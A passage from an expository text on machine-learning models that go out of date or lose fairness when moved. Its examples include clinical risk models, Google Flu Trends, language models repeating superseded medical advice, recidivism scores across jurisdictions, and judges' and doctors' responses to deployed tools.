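Testing on a random mix of years hid much of the drop in performance. With raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on the random mix but averaged only 0.76 when Nestor and colleagues tested it on later years. With the grouped codes, it scored 0.86 on the random mix and averaged 0.85 on later years.

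The models with grouped codes performed fairly steadily through 2012. A decade of changes in medicine seems to have affected the ranking of these patients by risk of death less than one change of software did. But a model can have a steady AUC and still be poorly calibrated. Nestor and colleagues cite a study by Davis and colleagues that followed models of acute kidney injury over nine years of hospital care. The models largely kept their ranking ability, but the calibration of several types got worse.

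### Missing and late inputs

Nestor and colleagues worked with stored records, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models that one healthcare organisation was using on patients. Each model ran for 18 to 24 months and made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time.

| Model's task | AUC: before launch, months 0–5, later | Calibration slope: before launch, months 0–5, later |
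| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

All four models got worse. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration worsened before ranking did, which fits the first two models well. In their first six months, their AUCs barely moved, but their calibration slopes fell clearly below 1, meaning their predictions had become too extreme. The conclusion fits the scan model less well, because its AUC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when the change in its slope was still within the margin of error.

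Kopanitsa then looked for measures that correlated with the calibration slope. The share of missing inputs correlated with it in all four models, and the delay before data arrived did in three. Patient demographics had almost no relation to the slope in any model. For the two acute-care models, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff hadn't finished when the model ran.

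Late data can make a model's predictions wrong even when the patients have not changed. In an invented example, doctors order a certain blood test for the 200 of 1,000 patients who worry them. Of these 200, 24 deteriorate (12%), compared with 16 of the other 800 (2%). A model can learn to predict a 2% risk when the result is missing, because a missing result usually means that no doctor was worried. Then the laboratory slows down, and half of the results arrive after the model has run. Now 900 patients have a missing result, and 28 of them deteriorate (3.1%). The model still predicts 2% for all 900, including 100 whose real risk is 12%.

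More patients now have a missing result, which changes the mix of inputs. A missing result also implies a higher risk than before, which is a concept shift. New equipment can have the same effect. If a hospital buys a faster analyser and starts testing everyone, having a result no longer indicates that a doctor was worried about the patient.

Kopanitsa's evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Missing data and poor calibration may both have increased over the same months for some other reason, and each model provides only about two dozen monthly data points. The study was also a weak test of whether changes in patients matter, because the patients changed little. For example, the share of ward patients who deteriorated stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Since staff were acting on the predictions, the models may also have changed some of the outcomes used to judge them.

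### How Google Flu Trends worked

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a model that went out of date. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, and publishes the figures one to two weeks later. People often search the web as soon as they feel ill, so Google tried to estimate that share from searches.

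Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States. They tested each one separately to see how closely its weekly popularity followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. Then they added up the best ones, and found that a set of 45 worked best. If $Q$ is the share of all searches that belong to this set and $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model is

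$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{Q}{1-Q}.$$

The two coefficients came from data for 2003 to 2007. For 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

With 50 million candidate searches and only 128 weeks of data per region, some were bound to match the flu season by chance. "High school basketball" was among the top 100, and "oscar nominations" came 81st. Neither made the final 45, which all had some connection to illness. Ginsberg and colleagues warned of another weakness, that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates up.

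The model's first failure was instead an underestimate, when a new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, report that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave, from March to August. They excluded two weeks of especially heavy news coverage.

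Nearly half of the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms. During the pandemic, people searched for these less than expected given the amount of flu. The outbreak also began in spring, and people who get flu in warm weather may use different search terms. This was a sudden concept shift, because the same volume of searches now corresponded to more flu than before.

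Google launched a new version of Flu Trends in September 2009 that used about 160 searches, more of them about flu itself. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with official flu surveillance data for the first wave of the pandemic, but Cook and colleagues had included those weeks in its training data, so this shows only that the new model could fit the first wave after the fact.

### Two years of overestimates

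The 2009 version erred in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, it put flu-like illness at 2.86% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 1.74%. In the worst week, which began on 13 January 2013, it estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%.

A high correlation does not rule out errors like these, because an estimate that is exactly double the true value every week still has a correlation of 1 with it.

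In *Google Disease Trends* (2013), Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google argued that the model's errors came from heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which had led many people to search for flu. The system had a filter for sudden spikes in searches, but its designers expected a spike to last three to seven days, and the extra searches continued for the whole season. The team had also left the model unchanged since 2009 because it had been doing well.

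Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, 2014) doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the overestimates. They think it unlikely that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of the bird-flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic. The estimates had also been about 65% too high in early 2012, a year before the season Google was trying to explain. Google's engineers had measured the error in percentage points, which makes estimates for a mild season look more accurate than they were.

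Lazer and colleagues put at least part of the blame on changes to Google's own search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could lead someone with a cold to make several searches about flu. If so, Google changed the search behaviour that its flu model relied on.

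Under either explanation, the same amount of flu produced more searches, so this was also a concept shift, and it lasted two years. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because Google didn't publish the list of searches. Google had a reason to withhold it, since searches for one of the terms rose immediately after the *New York Times* printed it in 2008.

Calculations by Copeland and colleagues help show how much of the error came from not updating the model. Refitting the same method to data through 2012 would have lowered its estimate for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%. That removes about 40% of the excess, so refitting alone wasn't enough. Elastic net, a different fitting method that gives each search its own weight and shrinks the weights towards zero, would have given 5.82%. The researchers made these calculations after the season, when they knew the answer, so the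 improvement may look larger than it would have been at the time.

In autumn 2013 Google switched Flu Trends to elastic net regression and added a correction for media coverage. The estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new version modeled the link between searches and flu any better or just lowered all the estimates.

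### Was Flu Trends useful anyway?

The fairest comparison for Flu Trends is with what health officials could have known without it. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested a rule that needs no search data and predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38.

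This comparison slightly favors the rule. Some doctors report late, so the CDC revises its figures for weeks, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the final ones. When they reran the test with the figures available at the time, for the weeks that had them, the rule's average error rose to 0.27 points, still below Flu Trends' 0.42.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, defend the system on other grounds. Google had always described it as a supplement to official figures, so they tested the two together. Their model corrected each new Flu Trends estimate using the official figures and Flu Trends estimates from the preceding weeks. The correction reduced Flu Trends' squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when Flu Trends had performed very badly. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. *Adaptive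 nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* likewise finds that adding Flu Trends to a model based on past flu levels reduced the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used.

So the searches did contain useful information about flu, but the amount of flu that a given number of searches indicated kept changing, and Google didn't update the model often enough to keep up. Regular official figures would have shown the model's errors within a couple of weeks. In 2014, Google started using these figures during the flu season, as Stefansen announced in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (2014). By Kandula and Shaman's measure, the new version was not much better. Google closed the public site in 2015 and offered the search data to research groups instead (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015).

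Few models get such quick feedback. At Kopanitsa's organisation, the outpatient clinics confirmed diagnoses two to eight weeks after the prediction.

### Language models and superseded advice

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Its *training cutoff* is the date when that collection ends. Without outside information, the model can't draw on a guideline published after that date. It may also have learned little about one published shortly before, because people keep writing about a new guideline for years.

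A change that happened well before the cutoff can cause trouble too, because the training text contains both the old advice and the new. If a share $w$ of the relevant text reflects the old advice, a model that only imitated its training text would answer an undated question according to

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = w\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose 9,000 pages describe a dosing rule that was in force for a decade, and 1,000 describe its replacement. A model that imitates these pages would give the old rule nine times out of ten. Nestor's models had the same problem after 2008, when old records outnumbered new ones in their training data.

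Real chatbots should do better than the imitator. Some newer pages say that the old rule has been replaced, and a capable model can use that to work out which advice is current. Developers also train models further on answers they consider correct. Both help only with changes that happened before the training data ended.

Live search can give a model information published after its training cutoff. So can *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. This resembles feeding fresh CDC figures into Flu Trends, but the CDC publishes one official series, while a web search may return the old guideline, the new one and a blog post based on an unspecified version. The model also has to run the search, and it may not do so if it can already answer confidently from training. A hospital can avoid most of these problems by limiting retrieval to a library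 of current guidelines, but then someone has to remove each old guideline when a new one replaces it.

### When outdated knowledge becomes bias

Many outdated answers are about equally wrong for everyone. Outdated answers become a form of bias when the errors fall mainly on one group, and the old kidney formula is a clear example.

The formula estimated how well the kidneys filter blood, using the patient's age, sex, race and level of creatinine (a waste product). The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. In the United States, patients who aren't yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their result is 20 or lower. At a creatinine level that gave a white patient a result of 18, a Black patient of the same age and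 sex got about 21, so only the white patient could start to build up waiting time.

In 2023 the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the formula had delayed. A chatbot that still applies the multiplier would repeat the delay for anyone who relied on its answer. In other decisions, the multiplier could help a Black patient. Doctors avoid some drugs when kidney function is low, so a higher result could keep a treatment available.

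The old formula can still affect a prediction model that has no input for race. Suppose a hospital fits a model to past records in which the laboratory calculated kidney function the old way. When the laboratory adopts the new formula, the recorded values of Black patients generally fall and those of other patients rise slightly. The model responds as if Black patients' kidneys had got worse and everyone else's had improved. If developers keep the old calculation so that the model's inputs stay consistent, they also keep the racial adjustment. To remove it, they have to recalculate kidney function in the old records with the new formula and fit the model again.

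## The portability trap: moving a fair model to another social setting

A hospital can refit its model with the new kidney formula and then check that the model misses disease equally often in Black and white patients. A model that passes this check is fair at that hospital, in one sense of the word, but it may not be fair in the same sense at another hospital.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) defines the portability trap as reusing a solution designed for one social setting in another, where it misleads or harms. It is one of five traps the paper describes. The others are framing (modelling only part of the system that has to be fair), formalism (reducing fairness to a formula), ripple effect (overlooking how a tool changes the people around it) and solutionism (assuming that the best solution involves technology).

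### Fairness as a reusable part

Programmers learn early to write code that works in different settings. A routine that sorts names should also sort prices, and programmers find such code more useful and more elegant. Likewise, standard machine learning libraries group problems by type of task, such as classification, so one algorithm can predict who will default on a loan, commit another crime or be a bad employee. The algorithm takes in a table and returns predictions, whatever the columns mean.

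Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness researchers kept this habit. A typical method fixes a definition of fairness and then looks for the model $f$ that minimises something like

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{unfairness}(f).$$

Here "unfairness" might be the difference between two groups' false positive rates, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce it. Other methods alter the training data, and one well-regarded method is a "wrapper" that makes any classifier's output fair. In each case, fairness is a module that a developer can attach to any model.

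The right definition of fairness depends on the setting. When software screens job applications, wrongly rejecting a good candidate ends that person's chances, while wrongly accepting a bad one means an extra interview for the employer. When a court uses a score to decide who waits for trial in jail, a false alarm can keep a harmless person locked up. A developer might reasonably equalise wrongful rejections across groups in the first setting and false alarms in the second, but a module that equalises one of these error rates doesn't equalise the other.

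A model's fairness also depends on who acts on its output. Suppose a developer guarantees that a court using certain thresholds will have a racial gap in detention of less than five percentage points. The guarantee holds only if the judges follow the score. If they overrule it more often for some defendants than for others, the gap could be much larger. The developer can study the judges and build their behaviour into the model, but the model is then fitted to that court and may not fit the next one, which has different judges. So the better a developer accounts for the social setting, the less portable the system becomes. Local concerns about fairness can also differ between courts that use a score for the same purpose, which limits portability further.

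Selbst and colleagues borrow an explanation from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. By their account, the engineers had allowed for different electrical standards, but not for how villagers might share a generator or how anyone would meter the electricity and pay for it. Akrich called the built-in expectations about how people will use a device its *script*. A device works as intended only where its script fits the setting, and in these villages it didn't fully fit. A risk score has a script too, which may include the expectations that a judge will read the score before deciding and that a defence lawyer can challenge it. Selbst and colleagues advise developers to write the script down, so that the next user can see which expectations don't hold in the new setting.

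### Which kinds of fairness survive a change in prevalence

Part of this argument can be checked with a calculation. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both of two groups, A and B. At the first hospital, 20% of each group has the disease. At the second, 20% of group A still has it, but only 5% of group B does.

| Per 1,000 people tested | Where 20% are ill | Where 5% are ill (group B, second hospital) |
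| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people flagged | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
| Well people flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of everyone flagged | 24% | 13.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% |

At the first hospital, the test satisfies equalized odds, demographic parity and equal positive predictive values. At the second, the same test satisfies only equalized odds. A patient in group A who tests positive there is probably ill, but a patient in group B who tests positive probably isn't.

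Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this pattern is general. They assume that prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups, while ill people in each group look the same in both places, and so do well people. Error rates then carry over exactly, and so does equalized odds. The share of a group that the test flags is

$$\pi \cdot \text{sens} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{spec}),$$

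which changes with the prevalence $\pi$ unless the test is useless. If sensitivity and specificity are equal in both groups, demographic parity survives only when prevalence rises or falls by the same number of points in each.

The second hospital could restore demographic parity by lowering the threshold for group B, and Asiaee and Aryan provide an algorithm that sets new thresholds without any outcome data from the new setting. But flagging more of group B would raise its false positive rate above group A's, so the model would no longer satisfy equalized odds. Asiaee and Aryan call equalized odds an attractive choice for developers who expect prevalence to shift. That is a good reason to prefer it for a model that will be moved, but it doesn't make equalized odds the right definition, because a patient in group B who has just had a positive result would care more about the 30%.

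The guarantee also fails if patients with the same diagnosis look different in the new place, as in the earlier example of two areas with different ultrasound referral policies.

### Skin photographs and intensive care

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out what has to stay the same between two settings for each kind of fairness to carry over. The gap in error rates between groups is unchanged if $p(x \mid y, a)$, the distribution of inputs $x$ among patients in group $a$ with outcome $y$, is the same in both settings. The gap in positive decisions is unchanged if $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of inputs within each group, is the same. The researchers then checked these conditions on two medical models.

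The first model identifies skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. The team trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American test cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian cases.

No single change explains this, and none of the conditions for fairness to carry over were met. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Some skin conditions were more common in one dataset than the other, even among people of the same age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, the American data had more eczema and psoriasis, and the Colombian data had more actinic keratosis (rough patches caused by sun damage). For one common type of growth in these women, the number of photographs also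 differed, with five in a typical Colombian case and three in a typical American one.

The second model predicted which patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 17,641 patients in general units and applied it to 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units, using the Boston intensive-care records that Nestor and colleagues studied. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. However, the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

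To make the model fairer, the team then adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where the measure of unequal error rates also rose, from 0.05 to 0.16. The adjustment had corrected for a pattern that didn't exist in the cardiac units. This is the best evidence here for the portability trap in its strict sense, because the fairness adjustment itself failed to transfer.

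### Chest X-rays and income

Two models are too few to show how often this happens. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six fitting methods, some of them designed to make models fairer. They tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often a model missed disease.

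The models that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. The team looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient trait, such as age or race. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. In the remaining eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. Only the Boston and California collections recorded race, so the results for race depend on the transfer from Boston to California alone.

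Moving a model can also create a gap between groups where there was none. One model, trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often. On Boston X-rays, it wrongly cleared ill women 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men. This error rate had risen for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The check in California was correct, but it couldn't have shown that the error rate would rise more for women in Boston.

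Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with data from only one place should choose a model. On average, picking a model whose internal representation revealed little about the patient's group worked better than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap at home. This doesn't contradict Jones and Glocker's proof about erasing group information, which covers only models used on a population that matches the training data. The rule has limits, though. For instance, sex causes real differences in breast cancer risk, so a model that ignored it would be worse.

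Newer work finds the same problem outside medicine. *Retiring Adult* had shown that equalising an income model's predictions in one US state doesn't equalise them in others. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on 80,000 Californians and tested in 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. Two standard ways of enforcing equalized odds left a gap above the chosen tolerance in all 11. The paper's own method, designed for such moves, came closest to the tolerance in every state.

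### Risk scores in other jurisdictions

Selbst and colleagues' main example is criminal courts, and risk scores do move between them. Courts in Florida, Wisconsin and several other states have used COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, note that states and even countries often adopt such tools with only minor adjustment. They trained models on records from Broward County, Florida, and from Kentucky, and found that a model from one place tended to predict less well in the other. They recommend training a separate model for each place and updating it over time.

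The Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) was developed from Swedish prison records. Its developers published the formula, and researchers have tested it in several countries. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) applied it to 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons. The AUC for violent reoffending within two years was 0.68, compared with 0.76 in Sweden.

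The formula also predicted too many crimes, partly because violent reoffending was less common in the Dutch data (16%) than in the Swedish data (21%). To correct this, the team lowered the baseline, so that a person whose risk factors add up to zero has a predicted risk of about 22% instead of 32%. They also multiplied the combined effect of the risk factors by 0.76, because the Swedish formula made predicted risks differ too much between people. After these changes, the average prediction matched the Dutch rate.

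Some of OxRec's inputs were defined differently or missing in the Dutch data. The Swedish data recorded whether a doctor had diagnosed an alcohol disorder, while the Dutch data recorded whether someone was "drinking a lot". In the Swedish sample, 48% had only the lowest level of education, compared with 19% of the Dutch prisoners, partly because the two countries define the levels differently. The Dutch data also didn't record immigrant status, which is one of OxRec's risk factors. The team could adjust the formula for the missing variable, but nobody could use these data to check whether the score was as accurate for immigrants as for everyone else.

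Later tests suggest that the ranking holds up fairly well in new settings. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* reports good performance after recalibration in 1,770 people. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* covers 970 people in Tajikistan and finds an AUC of 0.70 for reoffending within a year, compared with 0.74 in Sweden. The interval for Tajikistan runs from 0.65 to 0.75, so the true loss could be close to zero or about twice the observed 0.04. These results are better than the portability trap might suggest, but they concern accuracy, and a score can rank people about as well in a new country while still treating groups there unequally.

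This happened in Kentucky even though the formula stayed the same. Wang and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of judges who used a public risk score to decide whom to release before trial. White defendants gained more from the score than Black defendants across the state, but the two groups gained about equally within any one county. The statewide difference arose because judges in different counties responded to the score differently.

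Suppose judges in one county respond by raising the release rate by 20 percentage points for defendants of every race, and judges in another raise it by 5 points. Suppose also that 80% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants appear in the first county, and the rest appear in the second. The release rate then rises by 17 points for white defendants and 11 points for Black defendants, even though no judge has treated two defendants in the same county differently because of race.

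### Is a new setting more than a shift in the data?

Domain adaptation is a family of methods for carrying a model from one distribution to another. Selbst and colleagues think it offers limited help, because it represents a new setting only as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Much of the evidence above fits that description quite well. Schrouff and colleagues, for example, found through statistical tests that the patients, the diseases and the photographs had all changed in Colombia.

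Kentucky fits it less well because the counties differed in what Suresh and Guttag call $h$, the step from a score to a decision. A dataset of inputs and outcomes has no column for that step. Researchers could add one, and the difference between counties would then be a shift in the data like any other. So this is a fair criticism of the usual datasets, but not of the statistical approach itself.

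Some differences would remain even then. Suppose two counties have identical defendants, scores and errors, but one texts high-scoring defendants the date of their hearing and the other jails them. A false alarm is harmless in the first county and very serious in the second. Domain adaptation deals with a change from $P$ to $Q$, while here $P$ and $Q$ are the same and the loss $\ell$ has changed. A method that uses only inputs and outcomes would detect no difference between the counties, so Selbst and colleagues are right on this point.

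Jones and Glocker argue that any fairness problem can be turned into a problem of distribution shift, which sounds like the opposite view. In their approach, an expert draws a diagram of what causes what in the data and decides which influences are unfair. For example, a disease might be more common in one racial group because its members have worse access to healthcare, and the expert might count that influence as unfair. The fairest model is then the one that would predict best in a hypothetical population without those influences.

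But the mathematics starts only after someone has made an ethical judgement, as Jones and Glocker acknowledge. They call the result "no fair lunch": the same data are compatible with different causal diagrams, and a method that is right under one can be wrong under another. Their position is therefore closer than it looks to that of Selbst and colleagues, who worry that a module labelled "fair" carries one developer's judgement to places where nobody has made that judgement.

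In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga suggests a way to make the judgement afresh each time. The philosopher Michael Walzer held that different social goods call for different principles of distribution. Healthcare, for example, should be distributed according to need. Wielinga applies this idea to software that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud checks. If benefits should go to those who need them, wrongly withholding them is a serious harm whichever group the person belongs to, and the agency should above all avoid flagging people wrongly. Software that distributes something else might need a different standard.

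### One general model or many local ones

If both accuracy and fairness can fail in a new place, one might give up on general models. Futoma and colleagues (2020) lean this way in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*. They argue that researchers focus too much on whether a model works everywhere and too little on whether it is useful where doctors use it. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) make a related point in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Performance varies between places and over time, so past tests cannot settle whether a model will work in the next hospital.

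The main argument against purely local models is that many places have too little data. In Tajikistan, about 145 of the 970 people reoffended. Fazel and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a new model needs at least ten such events for each predictor, so these records could support about 14 predictors. OxRec has about 15, and using everyone's records to build a new model would leave nobody to test it on. Adjusting the Swedish formula was probably the better choice. Fazel and colleagues add that if individual risk factors have very different effects in the new place, adjustment isn't enough and researchers should build a new model.

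Causal transportability, a theory developed by Judea Pearl, Elias Bareinboim and others, is a more principled compromise. Researchers draw a causal diagram, mark the relations that differ between the two places, and work out which findings they can carry over and which they must measure again. This works well if only a few relations differ. More of them differed in an intensive-care example from Schrouff and colleagues, who use similar diagrams. There, a proposed method that keeps only the inputs meeting the conditions for fairness to transfer would have kept none.

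On this evidence, a general model with local recalibration is a sensible starting point for prediction, especially where records are scarce. But we can't predict much about a model's fairness in a new setting from the size of the gap between groups in the original one, or from a successful fix there. Someone has to measure fairness again in the new setting, using local outcomes for each group.

### Misabstraction

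A system designed for one place can fall into a similar trap, because the people who build it usually work somewhere else. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) define a misabstraction as a simplified description that leaves out something essential and causes trouble when people act on it in the real setting. They look for such omissions at four levels: the algorithm, the staff who operate it, the organisation around them, and the laws and norms that govern them all. At each level, they ask what the description left out, how the omission misleads the designers, and what could go wrong.

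The Dutch public employment agency called for bids to supply software that would match jobseekers with vacancies. The tender documents gave detailed requirements for security and privacy, but they set no minimum accuracy, overall or for separate groups, and didn't mention anti-discrimination law. Caseworkers could send feedback about bad matches, but the documents didn't say whether the software had to show the reasons for its matches. Jobseekers had no way to complain through the system. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement and still deliver software that works badly for older applicants, for example, and nobody would be in a good position to notice.

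Nobody had built the software yet, so these are predictions and not observed harms. The agency might also have had standards and a complaints office that the documents didn't mention. De Troya and colleagues accept this about the complaints office, but point out that existing staff might not know enough about the new software to deal with complaints about it. Their method is slower than running a statistical test and depends more on the judgement of the person using it. But an agency can apply it before it has a model or any data, when adding a requirement takes little more than a sentence in the contract.

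## The ripple effect trap: when a deployed model changes the people it predicts

Even with a perfect specification, the Dutch agency's supplier couldn't have known how people would behave once the matching software arrived. Jobseekers might fill their profiles with whatever words seemed to produce matches, and caseworkers might stop looking for vacancies that the software didn't suggest. Selbst and colleagues use the term "ripple effect trap" for the failure to understand how a technology can change the behavior and values of people in the social system it enters.

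In a ripple effect, using the model causes the mismatch, so data from before the launch can't reveal it. Most of the mismatches described so far had outside causes, such as a pandemic, new record software or a move to another state.

### How people respond to a new tool

Selbst and colleagues' main example is again the courtroom. A judge who used to hear a probation officer's advice and form her own view now sees a calculated score before she decides. She might defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company is intruding on her work. Her response may also change after she has seen hundreds of scores.

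People also use new technology in disputes they were already having. The computer scientist Rob Kling called this *reinforcement politics*. For example, the sociologist Steve Barley studied two otherwise identical hospitals that had just acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and now they argued over who should run the scanner and interpret its results.

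*Reactivity* means that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it, as when borrowers learn to game their credit scores. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, relies partly on a questionnaire that asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested. A defendant who guesses the question's purpose has a reason to answer "none". If the developers fitted the formula to honest answers, "none" is now weaker evidence of low risk than it used to be, which is a concept shift.

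A score can also change what a court is trying to achieve. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment: prevention, incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence, education, retribution and restoration. A risk score bears mainly on incapacitation, which means locking up people who would otherwise reoffend. A judge who has a number for incapacitation and none for rehabilitation may give incapacitation too much weight. Officials can also deliberately change what a score is used for. A county might adopt a score to reduce its jail population, then elect a government that uses the same score to keep people in jail.

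Selbst and colleagues present most of these effects as possibilities and recommend pilot studies to find out which occur. Several researchers have since measured how judges, doctors and members of the public respond to predictions.

### Judges and risk scores

Suresh and Guttag use $h$ for the step from a score to a decision. Testing the score alone doesn't cover that step, and they cite Kentucky as an example of the deployment bias (in the narrow sense) that can result.

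In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the law. Judges released many more defendants without money bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many of them would have paid bail anyway. More defendants also missed their hearings or committed crimes before trial.

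The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of this small gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson attributed the decline to judges returning to their old habits. Nobody oversees how Kentucky's judges use the scores, and a judge who ignores them faces no penalty. An evaluation after one year would have overstated the lasting effect, even if the score was as accurate in 2016 as in 2011.

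Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations to judges changed but the underlying predictions did not, and found that the recommendations affected judges' decisions separately from the scores. One plausible reason is that following official advice gives a judge some protection from criticism if a released defendant commits a crime.

Judges may also interpret the same advice differently for different defendants. Stevenson found that white and Black defendants in the same county gained about equally. But *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that a 2019 study found judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. The article credits Stevenson, but the study appears to be Albright's. Both findings could be true, because a county's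 average across all risk levels can hide a difference at one level.

In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac add that judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants, so $h$ may vary even within one court.

Kentucky later took judges out of some of these decisions. Albright (2025) describes a programme that ran from 2013 to 2017 and automatically released people with low scores who had been arrested for certain misdemeanours. This rule kept judges from returning to their old habits, but also from acting on anything the score left out, such as a threat against a witness.

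Results were better in a Texas county that adopted a risk score. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Caspers compared defendants booked just before and just after the change. Judges released more people without money bail after it, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Most of the difference seems to come from poor defendants, whom the policy was meant to help. This kind of comparison is a strong way to measure an immediate effect, but it can't show whether the effect later faded, as it did in Kentucky.

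### Doctors who get used to a detection aid

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who rely on these marks may search less carefully when the software is off.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of this question by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, when they used the software on only some patients, the rate without it was 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

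The doctors were also busier. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so fatigue or haste could explain some of the drop.

The detection rate with the software also supports this doubt. It was 25.3% (Healthcare in Europe, 2025), lower than the doctors' 28.4% before they had it. If the only problem were that doctors searched badly without the software, their rate with it should have been at least as high as before. The drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that something else changed too, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

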